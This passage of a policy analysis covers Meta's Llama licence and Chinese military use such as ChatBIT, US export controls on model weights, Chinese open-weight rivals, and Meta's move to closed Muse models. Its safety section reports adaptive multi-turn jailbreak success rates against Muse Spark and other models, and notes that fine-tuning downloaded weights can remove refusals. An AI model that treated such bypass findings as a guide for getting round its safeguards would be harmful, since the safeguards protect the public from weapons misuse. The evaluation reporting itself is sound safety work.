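The licence has more force against companies that have something to lose in an American court. A cloud company that hosts Llama can cut off customers who break the terms, and a defence contractor is unlikely to build a product on Llama if Meta could forbid its sale. Large Chinese companies with business abroad also have some reason to be careful. Clegg's announcement is evidence of this, because Lockheed Martin would not have needed an exception if everyone ignored the ban.

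But this defence of the licence implies that, until November 2024, the ban on military use probably restrained American contractors more than Chinese ones. The exception fixed that problem for the United States and its allies but did not make the ban any more effective in China. Cheung asked for stronger oversight, but no rewording of the licence would provide it. An effective restriction would have to apply before the weights are public, and some members of Congress wanted such a restriction by the time the ChatBIT story appeared.

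### Export law and the reaction in Washington

The Pentagon's public response was mild. Its spokesman, John Supple, told Reuters that open-source models had both benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities. The House committee on China noted the story on X. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the story showed the need for the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

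The ENFORCE Act would have given the Commerce Department clearer power to require licences for exporting AI models. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the bill could effectively stop American developers from releasing open-weight models. A developer can't apply for a licence for each of several million unknown downloaders, and would have to check who they were. Just Security argued that such checks would destroy the core of open access. CNAS thought policymakers should ask instead whether the world would rely on American AI or on China's increasingly capable open models. The bill expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

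McCaul had identified a gap in the law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian technologies need an export licence. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But its rules exempt anything "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Meta therefore needed no licence to release Llama 2 to everyone, though it would probably have needed one to send the same file privately to the Beijing Institute of Technology.

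It is debatable whether Llama fully meets that definition, because Meta attaches conditions to redistribution, but the Bureau of Industry and Security hasn't pursued the question. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American export control written for model weights. It limited the rule to "certain advanced closed-weight" models because it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also excluded closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

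None of the Llama models in the Chinese papers came anywhere near that threshold. The largest was Llama 2-70B, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations,

or less than 1% of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B comes to about 36%. The rule would therefore have left all of them uncontrolled even if Meta had kept them closed.

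The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The head of BIS told his officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Because the announcement was only a press release, the rule was not formally withdrawn. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that companies had to weigh the risks of compliance for themselves. That July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models, a position far from McCaul's. Two months later, Kaplan cited the plan in support of Meta's approach.

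BIS formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then the government had shown it could restrict closed models without that rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The order was surprising because BIS had long held that using software on an American company's server was not an export.

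Meta could not have obeyed such an order for Llama. In 2026, American export law therefore restricted developers that kept their weights more than those that had released them. Congress could require a licence before weights are published, but such a law might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building safeguards into any licensing system regardless.

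The rest of the November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will provide companies based in China with computing above a threshold equal to about 2,400 Nvidia A100s. That may hinder a Chinese company training its own frontier model, but it would hardly affect a team like ChatBIT's, which could have done its fine-tuning on a single A100.

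## How much Llama added to Chinese military AI

How much the PLA gained from Llama depends on what its researchers would have used instead. ChatBIT beat Vicuna, another Llama derivative, on questions in ChatBIT's own field, but that doesn't show it had to be built on Llama. By June 2024, when Zhang and colleagues published their article, Chinese developers had released more than a dozen open-weight models, and several handled Chinese far better than the Llama model the team had chosen.

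### Chinese alternatives in 2023

In August 2022, six months before Meta announced LLaMA, Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, a company that Tsinghua researchers founded, began offering the weights of a large Chinese and English model, GLM-130B, to researchers. The model takes up 260 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, too much for most small teams. On 14 March 2023, eleven days after the LLaMA leak, Tsinghua and Zhipu published ChatGLM-6B, which runs on a gaming computer. Baichuan, a Beijing startup, released a 13-billion-parameter model that July, and Alibaba released its first Qwen models in August and September.

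The table compares these models on two exams. C-Eval has nearly 14,000 questions in Chinese on 52 subjects, and MMLU is an older, similar test in English. Each question on both exams has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Released | Parameters | C-Eval (Chinese) | MMLU (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 13 billion | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | 6 billion | 38.9 | 40.6 |
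| ChatGLM2-6B | June 2023 | 6 billion | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| Baichuan-13B | July 2023 | 13 billion | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2-13B | July 2023 | 13 billion | 35.8 | 55.1 |
| Qwen-7B | August 2023 | 7 billion | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen-14B | September 2023 | 14 billion | 72.1 | 66.3 |

On C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam benchmark, LLaMA-13B did little better than guessing, and ChatGLM-6B scored ten points higher at less than half the size. Chinese developers reported all the scores, including those for Meta's models, and some of the later models may have been trained on similar exam questions. ChatGLM-6B can't have been prepared for C-Eval, though, because it came out two months before the test.

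LLaMA was weak in Chinese partly because fewer than a thousand of its 32,000 tokens were Chinese characters. Its tokenizer split other Chinese characters into fragments, up to three per character. In the spring of 2023, Chinese researchers added about 20,000 Chinese tokens and trained the model further on Chinese text. The new tokens cut one of their example sentences from 35 tokens to 16. The improved 13-billion-parameter version, Chinese-Alpaca-Plus, scored 38.8 on C-Eval, level with ChatGLM-6B.

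LLaMA's strength in English was still a good reason to choose it for ChatBIT. ChatBIT's subject was foreign armed forces, much of the public material about them is in English, and LLaMA-13B scored nearly six points higher than ChatGLM-6B in that language. LLaMA users had also published plenty of code for fine-tuning it. But Baichuan-13B beat LLaMA in both English and Chinese in July 2023, about four months after the leak and almost a year before the ChatBIT article appeared.

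At least one military supplier had both Llama and ChatGLM available and picked ChatGLM. DataExa, a Xiamen company whose reported clients include several branches of the PLA, announced in October 2023 that the platform behind its "Tianji" military model integrated ChatGLM, Llama and the internationally developed model BLOOM. Haver reports that video from the following month showed the product's intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM. By September 2024, DataExa was applying for a patent on a method that started from Qwen.

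DataExa calls Tianji China's first military large model. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, apparently about the same product, reports that PLA units already use the model to speed up decisions and that it needs specialised Huawei hardware. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work. DataExa's statement that it chose ChatGLM is more reliable than claims about performance, since the company had little to gain by misrepresenting that choice.

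ChatGLM-6B's original licence also ruled out military use, but Zhipu could give a Chinese supplier permission, as Meta later did for American ones. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List for helping to modernise China's military.

### What Chinese developers took from Llama

A developer can copy a model's architecture without using its weights. The architecture determines how many layers the model has, what each layer does and the order in which they run.

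01.AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023 by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, used Llama's architecture but said it had trained its own weights from scratch. Its first model, Yi-34B, came out that November and scored about 76 on MMLU, against about 69 for the much larger Llama 2-70B. Eric Hartford, an American developer, then pointed out that Yi had Llama's architecture with two components renamed, so programs written for Llama didn't recognise the model. 01.AI said it had renamed the components during its experiments, and agreed to restore the usual names.

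That training was the expensive part. 01.AI reported using 3.1 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took

6 × (34 × 10⁹) × (3.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ operations,

or about 160,000 times the estimate for fine-tuning ChatBIT. Llama's architecture saved 01.AI none of this. It saved the company from having to test many designs of its own, and it meant that existing tools such as llama.cpp and vLLM could run Yi with few changes.

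Meta hadn't invented most of that architecture either. Google introduced the basic design, the transformer, in 2017, and later developed a change to how each layer transforms its input. The method of keeping numbers in a stable range came from the University of Edinburgh, and the method of tracking word order, which many models now use, came from Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen. Meta's paper gave the settings, showed that the combination worked, and showed how good a fairly small model could become if it trained on far more text than was then usual.

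Three other Chinese companies, Baichuan, Alibaba and DeepSeek, acknowledged that their early models largely followed Llama's design. DeepSeek's early use of that design is the well-supported part of the link between Llama and DeepSeek that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, later described to the US Senate. DeepSeek had departed from the design by May 2024, when its second main model used a new way of storing earlier text in less memory. The model also split each layer into many small "experts", only a few of which process any one token. Meta adopted a design with experts for Llama 4 a year later.

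If Meta had published its paper but kept the weights, a company with the money to train its own model would still have learned most of this. The weights were more useful to groups without that money, and the ChatBIT team fits that description fairly well. The weights also gave Chinese engineers a working model to examine and test ideas on. Nobody has measured how much time this saved the Chinese industry, but months seem more likely than years because Zhipu and Alibaba were both training very large models before 2023.

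### From Llama to DeepSeek

PLA researchers were still working with Llama in late 2024. Haver describes five PLA patent applications, filed between June and December 2024, that involve generative AI in intelligence work, and three of them mention Llama. The National University of Defense Technology's application for processing satellite imagery refers repeatedly to Llama 2 7B and to Code Llama, a version for programming.

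Another of the three came six months after the ChatBIT article, from a group that included Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's two authors at AMS. They proposed fine-tuning a model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites, and mentioned Llama as one of several models they could use, along with BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan.

The AMS War Research Institute's application described fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, not Llama, through an interface. OpenAI didn't officially offer that closed model in China. NORINCO's researchers had presented a training loop for Llama 2-70B that August, but the company also had a Chinese option. In October 2024, one of its research academies applied to patent a military model based on ChatGLM. It proposed to train the model on data from spies, intercepted signals and satellites as well as public sources.

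DeepSeek then largely replaced other models in the public records. The company released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in purchasing documents from the PLA and the defence industry, the earliest from February. Some came from the same document, so the number of purchases is lower, but DeepSeek still appeared far more often than Qwen or ChatGLM.

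Two later searches found the same preference. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of documents requesting DeepSeek-based tools over six months. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records for an investigation that The Jerusalem Post republished in October 2025. It found that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen.

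These are small numbers for an army that posts around 25,000 notices a day on the platform Cheung and Lau searched. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won two or more. Most military AI isn't a language model, so these contracts don't measure demand for Llama or its rivals, but they suggest that the handful of Llama papers is a very small part of Chinese military AI.

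The examples involving Chinese models are more varied than the Llama projects. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of PLA purchasing documents from three years and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Others wanted it to control groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". According to Haver, the Beijing software company TRS reported selling a model for open-source intelligence to customers including two PLA universities. TRS built it on DeepSeek to do the same job ChatBIT was meant to do.

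A tender shows only what a buyer wanted, and some claims about finished systems are hard to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. The comparison unrealistically gives planners about 17 seconds per scenario, and no ordinary installation of DeepSeek could write about 200 assessments a second. Conventional simulation software presumably did most of the assessing.

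The military literature on DeepSeek contains mistakes too. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at a PLA artillery academy consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and the "more compact" V3 better suited. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. Perhaps the experts were thinking of smaller versions. Other PLA researchers worry that DeepSeek gives unstable answers, chooses targets too aggressively and has been tested on small samples.

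The PLA may also be using Llama under another name. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's only 70-billion-parameter model was made by training Llama 3.3 on R1's answers. If that is the model the laboratory meant, it was using Meta's weights six months after the ChatBIT story. A search for "Llama" would miss this use, and PLA authors have had more reason to omit the name since that story.

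Llama was replaceable even here, because DeepSeek had also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same way. The Qwen version solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard American mathematics competition, while the Llama version, which had more than twice as many parameters, solved 70.0%. The Llama version did better on difficult science questions, answering 65.2% correctly compared with 62.1% for the Qwen version.

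American chips look harder to replace than Llama was. Reuters found that 35 recent patent applications from the PLA's defence technology university and seven civilian universities with defence ties referred to Nvidia's A100, and 15 to Huawei's Ascend. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* notes that the PLA also uses Chinese language models trained on American chips, and argues that looser export controls would help its modernisation. Nvidia told Reuters that small quantities of old chips enable nothing new, and that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, which is now about chips and distillation and hardly involves Llama.

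### Chinese and American open models in late 2026

Llama 2, an American open-weight model, was well behind the best closed models when Meta released it, but it was still the obvious choice for many developers. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, gave Llama 2-70B a score of 39.9 on a combination of four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 the leading open model was China's DeepSeek V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B. It came within two points of GPT-4o on a similar comparison. The Japan Times reported that Zuckerberg called DeepSeek's model "very advanced", although its success undercut his case for having the world build on American models.

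Chinese companies have held the lead since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the models available on 3 December 2026 using an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Time since a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Open | 337 | 93 days |
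| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open | 323 | 177 days |

By this measure, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, which is three months behind the best closed model on sale. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 at four months. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the top four models on another index were closed and the next four were open.

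The American position had been much worse a few weeks earlier. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, and the American startup Reflection announced a model called Beam. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without those two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimated that they had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Muse Spark Open still ranked below Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both of which had been out for months. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, then became the leading American open model.

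Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, more than any other country's, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published on Guangming Online. Lambert finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality. Both can be true because there are many more good Chinese models to download.

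A PLA team choosing a base model today would have little reason to take an American one. It can get a better model from a Chinese company, one that works well in Chinese and has no American licence, and the developer might also help.

### Was Llama a head start?

The evidence fits the view that Llama was replaceable and soon replaced. ChatGLM-6B was available within days of the leak, and a better Chinese model of LLaMA's size followed within four months. By the end of 2023, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models about as large as Llama 2-70B. NORINCO's researchers presented their work with Llama 2-70B eight months after that. The known Llama projects all appeared too late for a lead of a few months to have made a visible difference.

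The other view is that Llama's early availability saved time and gave researchers practice. Cheung lists the techniques that Chinese military and security researchers applied to Llama, including low-rank adaptation, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and quantisation, all of which carry over to other models. Geng's later patent application shows someone with experience of Llama moving on to a wider choice of models. But a team could have learned the same techniques on ChatGLM, for which Zhipu published fine-tuning code within weeks. Llama probably gave PLA-linked researchers more practice in 2023 than they would otherwise have had, but it is hard to find anything the PLA can do today that depended on it.

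When Pomfret and Pang asked William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, about ChatBIT, he said he didn't see how anyone could keep China out, because its best scientists worked too closely with America's best. A 2023 CSET study had found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers published work related to general AI. DeepSeek's rise shows Hannas was right that ideas would reach China.

Hannas's argument is weaker for model weights. A scientist who has worked with American colleagues can take home knowledge of how to train a model, but not the trained weights or the chips needed to reproduce them. Llama was an unusual case because China could match it cheaply and quickly. His argument also leaves open how long China would take to match a better model, and a few months can matter to a military user.

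The small effect of a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 is poor evidence about what a much stronger one would do. ChatBIT answered questions, while the best models of late 2026 can carry out software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The PLA wants such abilities for attack. In March 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training system that could connect to DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". An attacker whose model could find software flaws three months before defenders had an equally good one could do damage that was never possible with ChatBIT.

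How much a release adds depends on how far the model is ahead of what China already has. On Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo added little for the PLA because it scored 14 points below a Chinese model that anyone could already download. Releasing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 would give the PLA a model 31 points above that Chinese one. Llama's record in China is therefore reassuring about open-weight models that trail the Chinese ones, as Meta's now do, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of releasing a frontier model.

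## Why Meta closed its best models and then released some again

Meta's open-weight models trail the Chinese ones partly because Meta stopped releasing its best models. Since April 2026 it has withheld the weights of each new leading Muse model and released only those of a small model and an older one. Zuckerberg had allowed for this in April 2024, when he told Patel that he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta built and that a large enough change in a model's capabilities might make releasing it irresponsible.

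### From Llama 4 to Superintelligence Labs

Llama 4 hurt Meta's reputation within days of its release in April 2025. Meta had advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the score belonged to an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that nobody could download. The version developers got ranked outside the top 30. Some critics also suspected Meta of training the model on benchmark questions. Meta denied this and blamed the uneven quality users saw on software problems during the rollout. It also delayed the release of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

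Zuckerberg then reorganized Meta's AI work under new leadership. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, according to The Next Web (2026). Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In mid-July The New York Times reported that Wang and a few senior colleagues had discussed dropping Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Meta responded that it would continue to train both open and closed models.

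In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he also told investors that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and wondered whether sharing those was "really just primarily helping competitors". A year earlier, in the letter that made his case on China, he had argued that competition in AI was so intense that releasing any one model would not give away a massive advantage.

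### The Muse releases

| Date (2026) | Model | Weights | How others can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's own apps, API by invitation |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Paid API |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | Paid API, at two prices |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Not released at launch | Through Meta |
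| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed | Through Meta |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Muse Model License |

Muse Spark was Meta's first new model in a year. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*, it led on some tests of health questions and image understanding but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Meta presented the closure as temporary. Wang said bigger models were in development "with plans to open-source future versions", as crypto.news reported, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as promising "new open source models" in the same family. Meta's shares rose 9% on the day of the launch. Investors may have been relieved that Meta had a competitive model again, so the rise doesn't show that they wanted it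 closed.

Three months later Meta began selling access more widely. It launched Muse Spark 1.1 with the Meta Model API, and Zuckerberg said the aim was to offer strong models "at very low cost", according to Fortune (2026). The model still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard.

Meta released the first weights in August, for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it had distilled from Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer is less than a tenth the size of the largest Llama Meta released in 2024. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company wouldn't say whether it would release its weights.

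Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that Wonder and Wonder Full rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Lambert broadly agreed and ranked them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model to date.

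### What Muse Spark Open is

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Like Llama 4, it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 42 billion parameters for each token. This makes it faster to run, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that it runs on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter the weights take up 1,632 gigabytes, which is too much. At one byte they take up 816 gigabytes and fit. Each token then needs about 42 gigabytes of weights, and one Mac reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so the limit is

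1,200 / 42 ≈ 29 tokens a second,

or up to twice that if both machines read at once. If every token needed all 816 billion parameters, the limit would be about 1.5.

Two high-end desktop computers are expensive, but many companies and laboratories can afford them. This weakens Zuckerberg's July 2025 argument to investors that the newest models were too big for outsiders to use. Many hosting companies can also run a model of this size, and seven offered Muse Spark Open through an API on the first day.

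Meta didn't say in its announcement which of its closed models the open one came from. Some observers noticed that it scored below Muse Spark 1.3 and suspected that safety training had damaged it. Lambert thinks it is much more likely to be version 1.2 with extra safety training, which would mean a loss of only one point on the index he uses. Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to release 1.2. The file name of the announcement's picture also supports Lambert's view, since it includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

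If Lambert is right, Meta sold the model for 71 days before giving it away, and by then it had both Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder to offer paying customers. Siegler, a technology commentator, had predicted in July 2025 that Meta would end up keeping its cutting-edge models closed and selectively releasing older and smaller ones. Google and OpenAI already did roughly this. Meta differs from them in the size of the model it released and how soon it released it.

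### What the two licences allow

Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open have very different licence terms. Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model, with no limit on the number of users and no list of forbidden purposes. A developer called arpecious has published a modified version, *Optime 30B*, whose page repeats Meta's description of Glimmer as purpose-built for autonomous agentic tasks.

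Apache 2.0 also has no ban on military use, so a PLA laboratory could build a successor to ChatBIT on Glimmer without breaching the licence. The old ban was practically unenforceable in China, so Meta gave up little by dropping it for Glimmer. But Meta can no longer call such use unauthorised, as it did in 2024.

The Muse Model License is much closer to Llama's. On Hugging Face, users have to request access before they can download the model, according to Mixpeek, a company that sells data-search tools. Lambert summarises the main conditions:

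- A product that uses the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence to deploy the model in this way.
- Users must accept an acceptable use policy.
- The terms also cover the model's outputs and anything built from it.

The terms let companies use the model for internal research and applications. Meta describes them as limited commercial terms that let many developers use the model for free.

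The new limit, $20 million in revenue a month, covers far more companies than the old limit of 700 million monthly users did. Many mid-sized firms earn the equivalent of at least $240 million a year, while only a handful of companies have that many users. Zuckerberg said the earlier clause was meant to secure a share of resale revenue. A revenue limit suits that purpose better, because a hosting company with few customers might well earn $20 million a month. Lambert notes that other open-model developers use similar limits to arrange revenue sharing with hosts.

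The condition on outputs partly reverses Meta's July 2024 decision to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models. Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether anyone can now safely train a model on text from Muse Spark Open. He also expects many companies to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. If the use policy repeats Llama's ban on military use, the ban will be just as hard for Meta to enforce against the PLA.

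### Safety before and after release

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, under which it rated models by how much they might help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta would not release a model rated "high" until safeguards reduced its risk to "moderate". The framework's successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably supervise an AI system.

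Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, concludes that without safeguards Muse Spark would count as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. Meta couldn't rule out that a public release would materially help someone pursue the kind of attack its framework describes. It rated the model's risk as moderate or lower for both cyberattacks and loss of control. In cyberattack capability, Muse Spark was well behind Anthropic's best model at the time.

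Meta then added three kinds of safeguards. The model refuses dangerous requests, one system detects people who keep making them, and another detects suspicious behaviour over longer periods. Only the refusals can carry over to a downloaded copy. The other two work only if Meta can see the conversations, which it can't do when someone runs the model on their own computer.

Muse Spark's refusals alone are weaker protection than the headline figures suggest. The model refused 98% of dangerous requests in one biology test, but Meta tested the finished product, not the bare model. In a broader test of harmful requests, automated attackers that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Someone with the weights could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

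Meta therefore had a reasonable safety case for withholding Muse Spark's weights in April. Wang made that case in June, when he told Bloomberg that elevated risks, including biological ones, had appeared early in training, according to Particle.news' *Meta's AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. But the idea of a closed model can't have come from these findings, because Wang and his colleagues were already discussing one in July 2025, when they had barely begun rebuilding Meta's AI systems and had no such model to test.

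Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the hardest steps in making and using such weapons, and the report's comparison makes the danger of release look smaller.

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

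Muse Spark did better than model A on chemical threats, worse on biological ones and equally well on the third test. If A's weights were already public, as the label suggests, a determined attacker would have gained only a little from also having Muse Spark's weights. Release would still carry some risk, because a second capable model gives attackers another option and Muse Spark may have been stronger in ways these tests didn't measure. Meta would need this kind of comparison to know how much its own release added to the risk.

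In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which was probably a later version of the same model. In the announcement, Meta said the model had undergone additional safety training and met the release thresholds in its safety framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It promised a full evaluation report later and didn't explain how a model from this family could meet those thresholds without the monitoring Meta had relied on in April.

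The extra training may have made the refusals much harder to remove, Meta may have changed its thresholds along with the framework's name, or it may have decided that other companies' open models were already so capable that its own would add little. The last would be a sensible reason. The model card on Hugging Face, which Lambert quotes, recommends adding further guardrails, but someone planning an attack would ignore that advice, even if a hospital would probably follow it.

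### Income and imitation

The commercial reasons for closing the models predate the safety findings and fit the timing better. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. By July 2026 Meta was selling access, and a company that charges for a model loses customers if other hosts can offer the same model for less.

Meta's prices show that it wants more than money from the API. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) lists two rates for Muse Spark 1.2, which powers Meta's programming assistant, Muse Code.

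| Rate | Per million tokens sent | Per million tokens received | 10 million sent and 1 million received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1.25 | $4.25 | $16.75 |
| Contributor | $0.10 | $0.20 | $1.20 |

Both rates are for the same model. Customers who pay the lower rate let Meta train on what they send and receive, as Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* explains. On the job in the last column, Meta gives up $15.55, or 93% of its standard price, for this data. Records of programmers at work are useful for improving a model that lags in coding. Meta got no comparable data from Llama because it couldn't see what developers did with the copies they downloaded.

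Income alone would take a while to justify the change. In the earlier illustration, where openness saved Meta 2% of its AI spending, closing paid better once it brought in an extra $2 billion a year at a 50% margin. If customers send ten tokens for every one they receive, the standard rate averages about $1.52 per million tokens. To take in $2 billion, Meta would have to sell

$2 billion / ($1.52 per million × 365 days) ≈ 3.6 trillion tokens a day.

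OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. Meta would thus need to sell over 40% of what OpenAI, the market leader, was selling a year earlier, all of it at full price. That is possible in a market growing this fast, but Meta could only have hoped for it in April 2026, when it was still admitting API customers by invitation.

The other commercial motive is fear of imitation, which Zuckerberg himself cited when he talked about helping competitors. The Next Web also attributed the April closure to this fear, saying that Meta didn't want to share its innovations with the companies it was trying to catch. CNBC reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek's use of parts of Llama's architecture had strengthened doubts inside Meta about open release. Yet Bloomberg reported the same month that Meta was itself using competitors' open models,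 including Alibaba's Qwen, to help train its next model.

Competitors can still distil a closed model through the API, as Anthropic has found, but closing it hides the architecture and weights and lets Meta cut off customers it catches distilling. The licence for Muse Spark Open extends to the model's outputs, which suggests that imitation still worries Meta.

Llama 4's weakness probably made the decision easier, because open release was worth less to Meta once developers had lost interest in Llama. The poor reception also led Zuckerberg to bring in new leaders, who had not built their reputations on Llama. But weakness can't explain why Meta continued to withhold its best models. By Lambert's account, Wonder is close to the best models on sale, and Meta still kept its weights private.

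### Why release anything?

Once Meta had a better model to sell, giving away an older one cost it much less. The release of Muse Spark Open three days after Wonder fits this commercial explanation well, but it would also fit a delay for safety training, so the date alone doesn't show which mattered more.

Demand for open models had meanwhile grown quickly, and Lambert describes hosting companies expanding and many businesses wanting a model they can own and adapt. He considers Muse Spark Open good enough for these businesses, and users' preference for Western models should help it. Releasing it gives Meta a chance to win back developers who left Llama, and a share of revenue from the larger hosts. The old argument about complements also still applies, because a good free model puts pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. But Meta now has its own prices to protect, which is a reason to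 release a good model rather than its best.

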